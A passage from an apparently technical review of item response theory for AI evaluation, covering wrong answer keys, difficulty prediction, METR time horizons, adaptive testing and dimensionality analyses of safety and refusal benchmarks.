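Ranking questions by how many of the ten best models fail them puts 183 wrong keys in the top 200, only seven fewer than the two-curve test. This fits the 2016 study of classifiers, which found that one good classifier's mistakes were the best predictor of discrimination. The two-curve test's lead is clearer across the whole ranking, partly because a count out of ten can take only 11 values and leaves many ties. A maintainer with time to check 200 questions could therefore use the count without fitting a model, though fitting one would help more with 800.

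If matters of taste also count as faults, 81% of the 874 questions with positive scores were faulty, compared with 3% of the rest. Because the rest are a much larger group, those percentages imply about 700 faulty questions with positive scores and 550 among the rest, so the test finds a little over half of the faulty questions.

The test is less accurate with smaller pools of models. Land and Bikel thinned the pool evenly, keeping a range from weak to strong models. Of the top 100 questions, 97% had wrong keys with 57 models, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. With 15 models, counting the failures of the ten best worked just as well, and with seven, a plain failure count did better, at 75%. Fitting four parameters per question therefore stops being worthwhile when the pool shrinks to about 12 models.

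All these percentages depend on GPT-5.4's judgments. In the experiments with planted noise, the researchers knew which labels were wrong, but here one strong model judged cases where strong models disagreed with the key. GPT-5.4 was also among the 114 respondents. Removing it left the ranking almost unchanged, which rules out a direct effect from its own answers but not a mistake that strong models share. If they all misjudge a question, its correct key will get a high score and be marked wrong. Land and Bikel reviewed by hand all the questions with scores above 0.05, except those from GPQA. They confirmed many errors but found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted a key where the choice was a matter of taste. In one case it seems to have relied on other models' miscounts of palindromes.

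### Where the wrong keys came from

The most common source was a mechanical rule for choosing the "better" response. RM-Bench starts from a good response and a flawed one and writes each in concise, detailed and formatted styles. Its hard version pairs the concise good response with the formatted flawed one, to test whether reward models give more weight to style than to substance. For chat prompts, 32% of the hard questions had positive scores, compared with 13% when both responses were detailed and 15% when only the good one was formatted.

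That excess may arise because the concise responses are too short to be useful, or because strong models share a bias toward formatting, which RM-Bench is designed to detect. The response matrix looks the same either way, so telling the two explanations apart requires reading the responses. In one case, the prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, and the supposedly better response is one sentence that restates the task, while the "flawed" response contains a working program.

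Automatic checks fail in similar ways. Unit tests passed a function that should round an average to the nearest integer but always rounds down. On a question about business etiquette in Japan, an older model acting as judge preferred a long response that claims women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

Other errors came from earlier benchmarks. A GSM8K problem asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer key gives 150, but the correct answer is 240, which is not among the options in the multiple-choice version. JudgeBench contains a problem about the path of a falling object whose correct answer is 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, introduced the error by turning the problem into a ten-option question with 198.7 as the key. JudgeBench copied that key, so the response it labels correct and the one it labels incorrect are both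 wrong.

Some questions have no single best answer. One from MATH lists the same point as two separate options that differ only by a space. In another, a carriage ride costs $15 for the first paid hour and "each hour after that is twice the cost", so three paid hours cost $105 if the price keeps doubling and $75 if it doubles only once. Such questions were more common further down the ranking.

### A reward model that agreed with wrong keys

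Wrong keys can also help in checking the respondents, because a model that works out its own answers should usually disagree with them. On the preference benchmarks, Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the keys their test flagged, while other reward models agreed with 38%. The Skywork model resembles the always-right classifier of the 2016 experiment, which matched every label, including the wrong ones.

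Skywork trained the model on 40 million preference pairs drawn from public datasets, and the benchmarks come from the same sources. The training data may therefore have included these questions with their keys, or the developers may have tuned the model towards the benchmarks. The model could also have learned the same rules of thumb that produced the wrong keys, such as preferring longer responses. Skywork has not released the training data for this version, and the answers alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right. On the factual benchmarks the reward models showed no unusual agreement with wrong keys, which suggests that the preference data is the cause.

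## Predicting the difficulty of new instances and the scores of new algorithms

Most of the estimates so far describe instances that the pool of algorithms had already attempted and algorithms whose results were already in the response matrix. A good fit to such data proves little, since a 1PL model fitted by joint maximum likelihood can adjust each difficulty separately and so reproduces every instance's success rate exactly, whatever the data. Prediction is a stricter test. If difficulty is a property of the instance, someone who has the instance but no results on it should be able to estimate its difficulty. If the fitted curves hold outside the pool, a new algorithm's results on a few instances should be enough to predict its results on the others.

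Passing the test would not prove that difficulty is independent of the pool. In the earlier example with test points at 7.8 and 8.1, a regression trained on difficulties from a pool of mostly single-cut rules would rate points just above 8 as hard, while one trained on a pool of mostly memorising rules would rate them as easy. Each would predict difficulty well for its own pool.

### Features, pixels and text

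Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) fitted a 1PL model to each of 18 benchmarks and trained regression models to predict an instance's difficulty from its features, pixels or text. The table gives their results on held-out instances for random forests (tables of features), the image network VGG16 (pixels) and a version of the language model BERT (text). The error is the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the difficulties, so always guessing the average difficulty would score 1.

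| Domain | Error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, software defects and liver disorders | 0.82 to 0.94 | 0.73 to 0.89 |
| Speaker recognition | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Characters and images described by features (six benchmarks) | 0.50 to 0.81 | 0.65 to 0.90 |
| Theorem proving and satisfiability problems | 0.54 to 0.82 | 0.69 to 0.86 |
| Digits, clothes and faces as pixels | 0.34 to 0.59 | 0.83 to 0.96 |
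| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 1.98 | 0.06 |
| Film reviews (IMDb and SST-2) | 1.48 to 1.50 | 0.01 to 0.18 |

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call the results more than satisfactory on 15 of the 18 benchmarks. That is fair for how well the regression ranks instances by difficulty, but generous for how closely it predicts the difficulty values. On the handwritten digits, an error of 0.34 means that the regression explains 88% of the variance in difficulty. It explains 26% for diabetes and only 12% for liver disorders, although the rank correlation for liver disorders is 0.89.

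The errors for CIFAR-10 and the film reviews are well above 1, so guessing the average would have been better. A regression that finds no signal should predict the average and score about 1, so these errors suggest overfitting. They don't show that the photographs and reviews lack the relevant information. The reviews were also a poor test because each benchmark had only 872 of them, and their difficulties were estimated from the results of just 12 systems in one and 10 in the other, so luck accounts for much of the variation. CIFAR-10 had 60,000 images and 156 systems, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found no easy explanation for the failure there.

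They also compared definitions of difficulty on the 12 benchmarks with feature tables. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.79 for the 1PL, 0.76 for the 2PL and 0.65 for the plain failure rate, so they recommend the 1PL. The gap between 0.79 and 0.65 is odd, because 1PL difficulty and the failure rate put instances in the same order when the matrix is complete, and only the spacing of the training values should differ. The published figures may contain a mistake, since the correlations for the failure rate with and without negatively discriminating instances differ by exactly 0.03 on all 12 benchmarks, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

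### Why MMLU difficulties are stable but hard to predict

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted a 2PL to the answers of 1,000 open-weight language models to all 14,042 MMLU questions. When they split the models at random into two pools of 500 and fitted each pool separately, the two sets of difficulty estimates had a correlation of 0.992.

They then tried to predict the difficulties from the questions. Nine features describe the structure of the question, such as the depth of its grammar, the rarity of its words, the share of named entities and the longest chain of words that signal reasoning steps. Eight others describe the answer options, such as how similar the wrong options are to one another. They also gave the whole question to a small text encoder, which turns text into a list of numbers, and fitted a linear regression to those numbers.

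| Predictors | Variance in difficulty explained on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| Word count | 0.6% |
| Nine structural features | 3.3% |
| Eight features of the options | 6.8% |
| Structural and option features together | 8.1% |
| Text encoder | 12.7% |
| Subject label alone | 13.5% |
| Text encoder and subject label | 16.0% |

The encoder did no better than a subject label such as "abstract algebra", so the subject may account for much of what it picked up. Paquin and Jain go too far when they treat its 12.7% as a ceiling and conclude that no method can recover most of the difficulty from the text. The encoder was small, they did not train it for this task, and they combined its output linearly. The text and the answer key also determine the difficulty almost completely, since anyone can run the 1,000 models on a new question. A predictor could do better than the encoder with much less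 computation than running all 1,000 models. For example, one strong model's attempt at the question might be more informative than any measure of the question's grammar.

A question's difficulty can be stable but hard to judge from its text because it depends on what the models have learned. "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the capital of Palau?" have the same length and grammar, but training data contains far more about Paris than about Ngerulmud. If two pools of models are trained on similar text, the same question will be harder for both. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) suggest that a question is difficult for language models if they saw little similar text in training, but they did not test this.

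Wrong answer keys have the same effect. Another team had rechecked 5,984 of the questions and found errors in 374. The faulty questions had an average difficulty of 1.86 in Paquin and Jain's fit, against −0.10 for the others. A question with a wrong key gets a high difficulty estimate from any pool of competent respondents, though its wording may be ordinary.

How well features predict difficulty also depends on the IRT model. When Paquin and Jain replaced the 2PL with a 1PL, the share of variance that the nine features explained rose from 7.9% to 10.4% for science and mathematics questions and from 3.8% to 6.8% for the rest. In a 2PL, questions with a discrimination near zero can have extreme difficulties, which may not correspond to anything in the text.

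The correlation of 0.992 is also weaker evidence of stability than it seems. Random halves of one pool contain the same mixture of models, and this pool had many near-copies. Its 1,000 entries include only 869 distinct models and 50 combinations of family and size. In a harder test, Paquin and Jain compared 99 early models, such as Pythia and Llama 2, with 606 recent ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2. The correlation fell to 0.832, whereas estimation error alone would have lowered it only to 0.967. With that error corrected for, about a quarter of the variance in difficulty did not carry over from one generation to the next. So 500 models are enough to estimate difficulty precisely for models of the same kinds, but the values change with newer models.

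### Predicting answers instead of difficulties

Truong and colleagues instead predicted difficulty as part of the fit, using 22 datasets and 172 language models. In their version of the 1PL, difficulty is a linear function of the question's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers from the language model Llama 3 8B. A new question's difficulty can therefore be predicted from its embedding, without collecting answers from a pool of models. They call this amortised calibration because the function is fitted once and reused for all later questions.

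They measured how well the method predicts answers by AUC, which here is the chance that a random correct answer had a higher predicted probability of being correct than a random wrong one. The AUC was about the same as with ordinary calibration, on both training and test data. It isn't comparable with the 12.7% of the variance, because a method can separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well while making large errors about individual difficulties. In the joint regression for all the datasets, they also put a short description of the dataset before each question, which may help in the same way as the subject label does on MMLU.

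Embeddings are hard to interpret, and a regression on them may fail on unfamiliar kinds of question. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026; not the team behind *Lost in Benchmarks?*) instead had a language model rate what each question demands. They wrote rubrics for 18 demands, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every demand, from 0 to 5 or more. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of five people. The rated collection is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

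For each of 15 language models, they trained a random forest to predict success from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The forests' average AUC was 0.84 on held-out questions from familiar tasks, the same as for a version of Llama trained directly on the text of the questions. When they held out whole tasks, the forests averaged 0.81 and the Llama version 0.79. When they held out whole benchmarks, the forests' average fell to 0.75, and the text-based predictors' scores fell much further.

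Some of the 0.84 probably comes from telling benchmarks apart. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27% on a set of chemistry tasks to 99% on date arithmetic, so a predictor that only recognised the benchmark would do much better than chance. The 0.75 is more meaningful because the predictor had no results from the benchmark it was predicting. Even so, part of it may come from separating easy benchmarks from hard ones rather than ordering the questions within each.

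The ratings can explain a model's failures as well as predict them. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an ability of 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, meaning that it should succeed half the time on problems that demand that level. A typical GSM8K problem demands about 2, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K was 90.5%. It scored only 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems with several demands around 4 and 5. On GPQA it scored 59.1%, although GPQA demands less reasoning than the easy version of OlymMATH, on which it scored 61.8%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the GPQA score to the benchmark's high demands for scientific knowledge, which a single difficulty value could not show.

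Zhou and colleagues object that item response theory yields parameters that depend on the pool and that it cannot predict results on new instances. Their own ratings stay the same when the pool changes, but the 2022 regressions, which some of the same researchers built, did predict difficulty for new instances. The ratings also do not measure difficulty by themselves, because a given demand lowers the chance of success more for some models than for others, and the random forest has to learn this from each model's results.

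### Human time as difficulty

METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measure, takes difficulty from outside the response matrix altogether. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it estimates how long a human expert would need for each task and fits a logistic curve to each AI agent's successes and failures. With *t* for the human time and *h* for the agent's time horizon, the curve is

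$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

This is a 2PL with log<sub>2</sub> *t* in place of the estimated difficulty and a slope β for each agent instead of each task. Each agent's estimate is unaffected by other agents' results. An agent with a two-hour horizon and β = 0.6 has a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task, 77% on a half-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour task.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It estimated difficulty with item response theory and replaced the straight line between log human time and AI difficulty with a flexible curve. The relation was close to linear over most of the range, which is good evidence that people and AI systems find broadly the same tasks hard. But the curve was nearly flat between about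 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI than a three-minute one. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons from the flexible curve also predicted held-out results better than those from the straight line.

Human times are also uncertain. METR averages the times of only those people who completed the task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting failed attempts raises AI horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor also multiplies every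 horizon by that factor, so it doesn't affect the growth rate.

The longest tasks cause the most trouble. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but strong agents soon solved most of them. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the times humans need for long tasks are more often guessed than measured. In the same month, METR (2026) reported that correcting a fitting mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less. When nearly all the tasks are too easy, the estimate depends on how the fitted curve extends beyond them.

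METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 20. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were still weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. If a coding task and a judgment task take people equally long but AI agents do much better on the coding task, human time alone cannot measure the difficulty of both.

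### Choosing the next question for a new algorithm

Once item parameters have been estimated from a pool of algorithms, a new algorithm can be scored on a subset of the questions. Computerised adaptive testing picks each question based on the answers so far, usually choosing the one with the most information at the current ability estimate. In a 2PL, this information is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*).

Suppose a bank contains four questions, and all we know about the new algorithm is that abilities in its population have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The initial ability estimate is therefore θ = 0. The table shows each question's information at this estimate and at the updated estimate after each possible answer to question A.

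| Question | *a* | *b* | At θ = 0 | If A is right (θ = 0.49) | If A is wrong (θ = −0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0 | 0.56 | | |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| C | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| D | 2 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.07 |

Question A comes first because it has the most information at 0. If the algorithm answers correctly, the most probable ability given the answer and the population solves

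$$\theta=1.5\left(1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.5\theta}}\right)$$

which gives θ = 0.49. The next question is then B. After a wrong answer the estimate is −0.49 and the next question is C, which is easier. Question D has the highest discrimination but is too hard to be the best choice in either case. The standard error of the ability falls from 1 to 0.82 after the first answer and to about 0.7 after the second if the algorithm gets A right and goes on to B.

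In a 1PL model, all questions have the same discrimination, so an adaptive test can save questions only by matching difficulty to ability. A question at exactly the right difficulty supplies 0.25 units of information, and one that is two logits too easy or too hard supplies 0.105. If a random question is typically that far off, an adaptive test needs about 58% fewer questions than a random test to reach the same precision.

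Truong and colleagues found a similar saving in a simulation with 200 artificial test takers. Adaptive testing reached a reliability of 95% with 53% fewer questions than random selection on average, and up to 86% fewer. But the 1PL itself generated the simulated answers, so the result shows how much adaptive testing saves when the model is true. Their count for AIR-Bench, a set of safety questions, is also puzzling. They report reaching 95% with 31 questions, but at 0.25 units each, 31 questions supply at most 7.75 units, which gives a reliability of only about 89% when abilities have a standard deviation of 1. Reaching 95% should take at least 76 questions.

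A small bank may have no question of the right difficulty, so Truong and colleagues trained a language model to write questions of a specified difficulty. The difficulty of the new questions was usually within 0.15 of the target, but they measured it with the same predictor they had used to train the model. Tests with real models were less conclusive. For eight models outside the calibration pool, abilities estimated from the generated questions had a correlation of 0.81 with those estimated from the original questions, with a 95% interval from about 0.25 to 0.96.

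### Adaptive tests and fixed subsets against random ones

Real models are a better test of adaptive selection. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used the results of 102 language models to fit a 2PL to each of six benchmarks. They then tested six other models, using between 61 and 94 versions of each saved during training. The 102 models included no relatives of these six, so the item parameters came from other model families.

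The adaptive method, Fluid Benchmarking, was compared with two methods that choose questions at random, one that reports accuracy and one that estimates ability from the 2PL. The comparison used rank distance and variation, and lower is better for both. Rank distance is the difference between a model's ranks on two benchmarks that target the same capability, such as MMLU and ARC Challenge. Variation is how much a model's score jumps between successive saved versions, relative to its total change over training.

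| Method | Rank distance with 10, 100 and 500 questions | Variation with 10, 100 and 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, accuracy | 20.0, 16.9, 9.1 | 29.0, 19.8, 10.2 |
| Random questions, 2PL ability | 14.1, 10.6, 8.4 | 18.2, 17.8, 10.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1, 8.7, 8.3 | 10.7, 6.1, 4.9 |

With 100 questions, most of the improvement in rank distance comes from scoring with the 2PL, and most of the reduction in variation comes from choosing the questions adaptively. The improvement in rank distance nearly disappears at 500 questions, so someone who can run that many loses little by picking them at random. The remaining distance of about 8 ranks probably reflects real differences between the paired benchmarks, which no choice of questions can remove. The reduction in variation persists at 500 questions, which helps developers tell whether a model is still improving.

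Two earlier methods, tinyBenchmarks (2024) and metabench (2025), also use item response theory to shorten benchmarks, but they give every model the same subset of questions. In Hofmann and colleagues' comparison, the 100 questions per benchmark from tinyBenchmarks had a much better rank distance than 100 random questions (9.8 versus 16.9) but worse variation (30.5 versus 19.8). The metabench subsets, which averaged 143 questions, had a rank distance of 8.7 and a variation of 17.9. A fixed subset can therefore rank models well and still be a poor way to follow one model through training, because many of its questions will be far too easy or far too hard at any given stage.

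The number of questions needed also changes during training. Hofmann and colleagues tried stopping each test when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. With this rule, testing one model took about 20 HellaSwag questions at the beginning of training and more than 80 midway. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same adaptive loop to safety tests.

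Adaptive selection tends to avoid faulty questions, because a question's information is proportional to the square of its discrimination, *a*², and a wrong answer key usually lowers *a*. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.01 known labelling errors per 100 MMLU questions selected by Fluid Benchmarking, compared with 0.75 per 100 selected at random. Avoiding faulty questions helps rank models, but it makes an adaptive test useless for finding the errors.

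### Forecasts beyond the calibration pool

Truong and colleagues also tested predictions of individual answers. They scored a model on 50 random questions and predicted its answers to 50 others. The 1PL had an AUC of 0.78, while the model's average score had an AUC of 0.5. They conclude that the average score generalises badly, but the comparison is unfair because an average score gives the same prediction for every question, and a constant prediction always has an AUC of 0.5. A fair baseline would have combined the average score with each question's success rate in the pool.

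They even forecast the performance of models that had answered no questions. Using 67 models with known training compute, they predicted ability from the logarithm of that compute. The AUC was 0.82 for new models and new questions, close to the 0.84 on the training data. This is less impressive than it looks, because they had found that question difficulty supplies much of the predictive power, so a forecast that gave all the new models the same ability might not have done much worse.

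Forecasts are least reliable for a model that is stronger than every model in the calibration pool. Hofmann and colleagues note that questions no calibration model solved all get practically the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test soon gives a stronger model these questions, but the fitted parameters do not distinguish slightly harder ones from much harder ones. They address this by regularly refitting the IRT model with new results. Paquin and Jain's comparison of early and recent models suggests that ordinary questions need refitting too, since the order of difficulty changed between generations, and not only among the hardest questions.

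## Tests of the assumptions on language-model data

An item response model with a single ability parameter per language model can predict held-out answers fairly well even if its assumptions are false, because strong language models do better than weak ones on most questions. Several studies from 2026 test the assumptions more directly, by comparing different statistical models on the same response matrix or by looking for patterns that ability and difficulty don't explain.

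### One refusal score or several

HarmBench is a set of requests that a safe language model should refuse. HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, gives each model one HarmBench score. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested whether that score could reflect a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. They chose HarmBench because nearly every model passed nearly every item in the leaderboard's three other refusal datasets, while the pass rate on HarmBench was 67%.

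Their response matrix had 81 language models and 398 items. Of the items, 199 were direct harmful requests, 99 put a harmful request inside a longer scenario, and 100 asked for copyrighted text. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which were both among the 81 models, graded each response on a five-point scale, and a response passed only if both gave it a perfect grade.

A multidimensional version of the 2PL lets success depend on several abilities at once:

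$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_1\theta_1+a_2\theta_2+\dots+d)}}$$

In an exploratory fit, the program estimates every discrimination from the responses alone. In a confirmatory fit, the analyst decides in advance which ability each item depends on and sets its other discriminations to zero. In one confirmatory fit, Stewart and colleagues gave each of the three types of request its own ability and let the abilities correlate. In another, they grouped the items by HarmBench's seven topics, such as cybercrime and misinformation.

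They hid a random 20% of the responses, fitted each model to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They repeated this for five different splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the fitted model gave to the observed response. The last column converts the loss into a typical value of *p*.

| Fit | Fitted quantities | Log-loss | Typical *p* |
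|---|---|---|---|
| One ability, 2PL | 877 | 0.470 | 0.63 |
| One ability, 1PL | 479 | 0.330 | 0.72 |
| One ability, 3PL | 1,275 | 0.322 | 0.72 |
| Two exploratory abilities, 2PL | 1,754 | 0.287 | 0.75 |
| Ten exploratory abilities, 2PL | 8,770 | 0.284 | 0.75 |
| One ability per type of request, 2PL | 1,039 | 0.258 | 0.77 |
| One ability per topic, 2PL | 1,363 | 0.255 | 0.77 |

The gap between 0.470 and 0.258 makes the evidence against a single ability look much stronger than it is, because the one-dimensional 2PL fit went wrong. The published AIC values (twice the number of fitted quantities minus twice the log-likelihood) imply a log-loss on the training responses of about 0.47 for the 2PL and 0.31 for the 1PL. A 1PL is a 2PL with equal discriminations, so a 2PL fitted by maximum likelihood would do at least as well as a 1PL on the same training data.

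The estimation method may have caused the problem. Stewart and colleagues used variational inference, a fast approximation to a full Bayesian analysis, in py-irt. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, report that the prior outweighs the data when they use this method to fit a 2PL or 3PL to language-model results, so they switched to another method for those two models. The estimation method can't be the whole explanation, though, because it gave sensible results for the multidimensional fits.

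Stewart and colleagues make a fairer comparison between the best single-ability model, which had a loss of 0.322, and the three-ability model, which had a loss of 0.258. The three-ability model had the lower loss in all five splits. It also did better when every item had the same discrimination, with a loss of 0.263 against 0.330. So one ability is not enough for HarmBench, but the improvement from using three is modest.

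Much of the improvement comes from the copyright items. Ability on these items correlated at 0.45 with ability on direct requests and at 0.60 with ability on requests inside a scenario, while the latter two abilities correlated at 0.79. Stewart and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that whether a language model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text. When they dropped the copyright items, two abilities still beat one in every split, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. Someone who wants a single refusal score could therefore leave out the copyright items and lose little.

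The hidden responses came from language models and items that also appeared in the training data. The test shows that three abilities predict missing responses in this matrix better than one, but the same three may not describe a new set of language models.

### Matching models from different developers

Stewart and colleagues also tested for differential item functioning (DIF), in which group membership matters even at equal ability. Their groups were 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. They divided the models into three bands by estimated ability and compared the two developers within each band, using a standard method called the Mantel–Haenszel test. For each item it combines the bands into a single odds ratio:

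$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_s A_sD_s/N_s}{\sum_s B_sC_s/N_s}$$

In band *s*, *A* and *B* are the numbers of passes and failures in one group, *C* and *D* are the same for the other group, and *N* is the total number of models. Suppose six of eight models from the first developer pass an item in one band, but only one of four from the second does. The odds of passing are 3 to 1 for the first group and 1 to 3 for the second, so the ratio for that band is 9. A ratio near 1 means that equally able models do about equally well on the item, whoever made them.

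To find out how large a ratio could arise by chance, they simulated 5,000 response matrices without any group differences. They flagged an item only if its ratio was more extreme than the largest ratio in 95% of the simulated matrices.

When models were matched on one overall ability, the test flagged 13 of the 398 items. It flagged only one when they were matched on their ability for the relevant type of request, possibly because the overall score combines different strengths. Suppose one developer's models pass 90% of the 298 harmful requests and 50% of the 100 copyright items, while another's pass 80% of both. All of these models pass about 318 items, so they have similar overall scores, but their pass rates on the copyright items differ by 30 percentage points. Matching them on copyright ability removes this difference.

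Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that it would remove the difference even if the first developer had done a worse job on copyright, because they estimated the narrower abilities from the same items they were testing. The drop from 13 to one is therefore not evidence that the developers' models behave alike.

The drop also looks smaller with a less strict threshold. With a separate 5% cutoff for each item, about 20 of the 398 items should exceed their cutoffs by chance, but 94 did with matching by overall ability and 50 did with matching by type of request. Some of the excess could arise because models from one developer share training methods and data, while the simulations treated all models as independent.

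A comparison of 48 closed models with 33 open-weight ones flagged no items for DIF under the strict threshold, although the closed models passed 78% of items and the open ones 51%. A difference in average performance is not DIF, because members of a less able group should do worse on every item by the amount that their ability predicts.

DIF also appears in larger pools. Paquin and Jain compared families of open-weight models on MMLU, with Llama models as the reference group and ten ability bands. Between 30% and 45% of the questions showed at least moderate DIF, depending on the family. Models in a family are often small modifications of one original model, whose quirks may account for many of these differences.

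Finding DIF is harder when the groups barely overlap in ability. A question that leaked into training data is easier for models that saw it than for equally able models that didn't, so leakage is a form of DIF. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, first tried to detect it by comparing models released before and after each benchmark. Among 69 models, the few that predated a benchmark were all weak. On GSM8K, the estimated advantage of the newer models was positive when every question had equal weight and negative when questions with more precise estimates had more weight.

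They then compared each question with a paraphrase of it, so each model served as its own control. To check this method, they used models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Those models' accuracy rose by 19 percentage points more on the original wording than on the paraphrases, while models trained only on legitimate data showed no such gain. Among 47 public models, the rankings from original and paraphrased questions correlated at 0.997. DIF can therefore be real without affecting a ranking much, at least when it helps most models about equally. The 47 models are now old and come from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5.

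Translation is another way to keep the models fixed and change only the question. Dhar and colleagues gave about 100 models the same questions in up to 11 languages and estimated the item parameters separately for each language. On a set of mathematics problems, the average rank correlation between pairs of languages was about 0.48 for 2PL difficulties and only about 0.10 for discriminations. Within a language, estimates from the two halves of the model pool agreed well, so estimation error is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement between languages. A question that separates strong models from weak ones in English may hardly do so in Swahili.

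### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

HarmBench covers only one aspect of safety. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected the responses of 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks, which together had 5,067 usable items. They fitted a 2PL to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight ability estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score on every item, to see how few underlying abilities could account for the correlations among the eight estimates.

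One factor explained 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The three factors were labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness but had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm.

The evidence for three factors is weaker than the evidence against a single factor. Two of the three factors each depend mainly on two benchmarks, and one of the statistical criteria favours two factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. The percentages also depend on which benchmarks are in the suite. Replacing the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA with another test of refusal would probably have raised the first factor's share.

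One of the eight, OR-Bench-Hard, contains harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes by answering them. Ability on it correlated between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, where a model passes by refusing. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a single ability to all the items, the OR-Bench-Hard items mostly had negative discriminations. Anyone who treated negative discrimination as a sign of a faulty item would flag much of OR-Bench-Hard, only because models pass it by answering rather than refusing.

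The same conflict affects averages, because a model that refuses everything scores higher on most of the suite but lower on OR-Bench-Hard, and the two effects partly cancel. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 25 items to estimate how models rank on the average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.79, and it rose to 0.96 when they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score so that all three benchmarks measured strictness.

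Capability benchmarks have more in common. In the MMLU study, models' ability in science and mathematics correlated at 0.965 with their ability in other subjects. But a single ability can fit poorly even when there is a strong common factor. Federiakin fitted one factor to the scores of 3,792 models on six benchmarks. All six followed it closely or fairly closely, but the model's error index was 0.30, well above the usual limit of 0.08. Models that scored higher on HellaSwag than the factor predicted tended to score lower than predicted on TruthfulQA, and those that scored higher than predicted on MMLU tended to do so on GSM8K too.

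Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also checked how reliably a separate discrimination can be estimated for each item from a pool of this size. They randomly split the models into two halves, fitted a 2PL to each, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. Without priors, those items kept on average only 28% of their discrimination in the second half on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. Some loss is inevitable, since the 25 highest of several hundred estimates will include many that are high by luck.

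With separate priors on the discriminations and intercepts, the items kept 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. These figures are encouraging, but they are partly a result of the priors, which pull the estimates in both halves towards the same values. A prior strong enough to make all discriminations equal would give 100% without any information about the items.

Support for giving each item its own discrimination depends on the criterion used. A likelihood-ratio test and AIC favour the 2PL over the 1PL on all eight benchmarks, but BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, favours the 1PL on seven. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the BIC result aside because the estimated discriminations vary about tenfold within each benchmark. This variation is weak evidence in a small pool, where estimation error alone can produce a wide spread.

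Their shortened tests are better evidence because the researchers chose the items using 75% of the models and tried them on the rest. Each of the three abilities has a fixed test of 25 items.

| Ability | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
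| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

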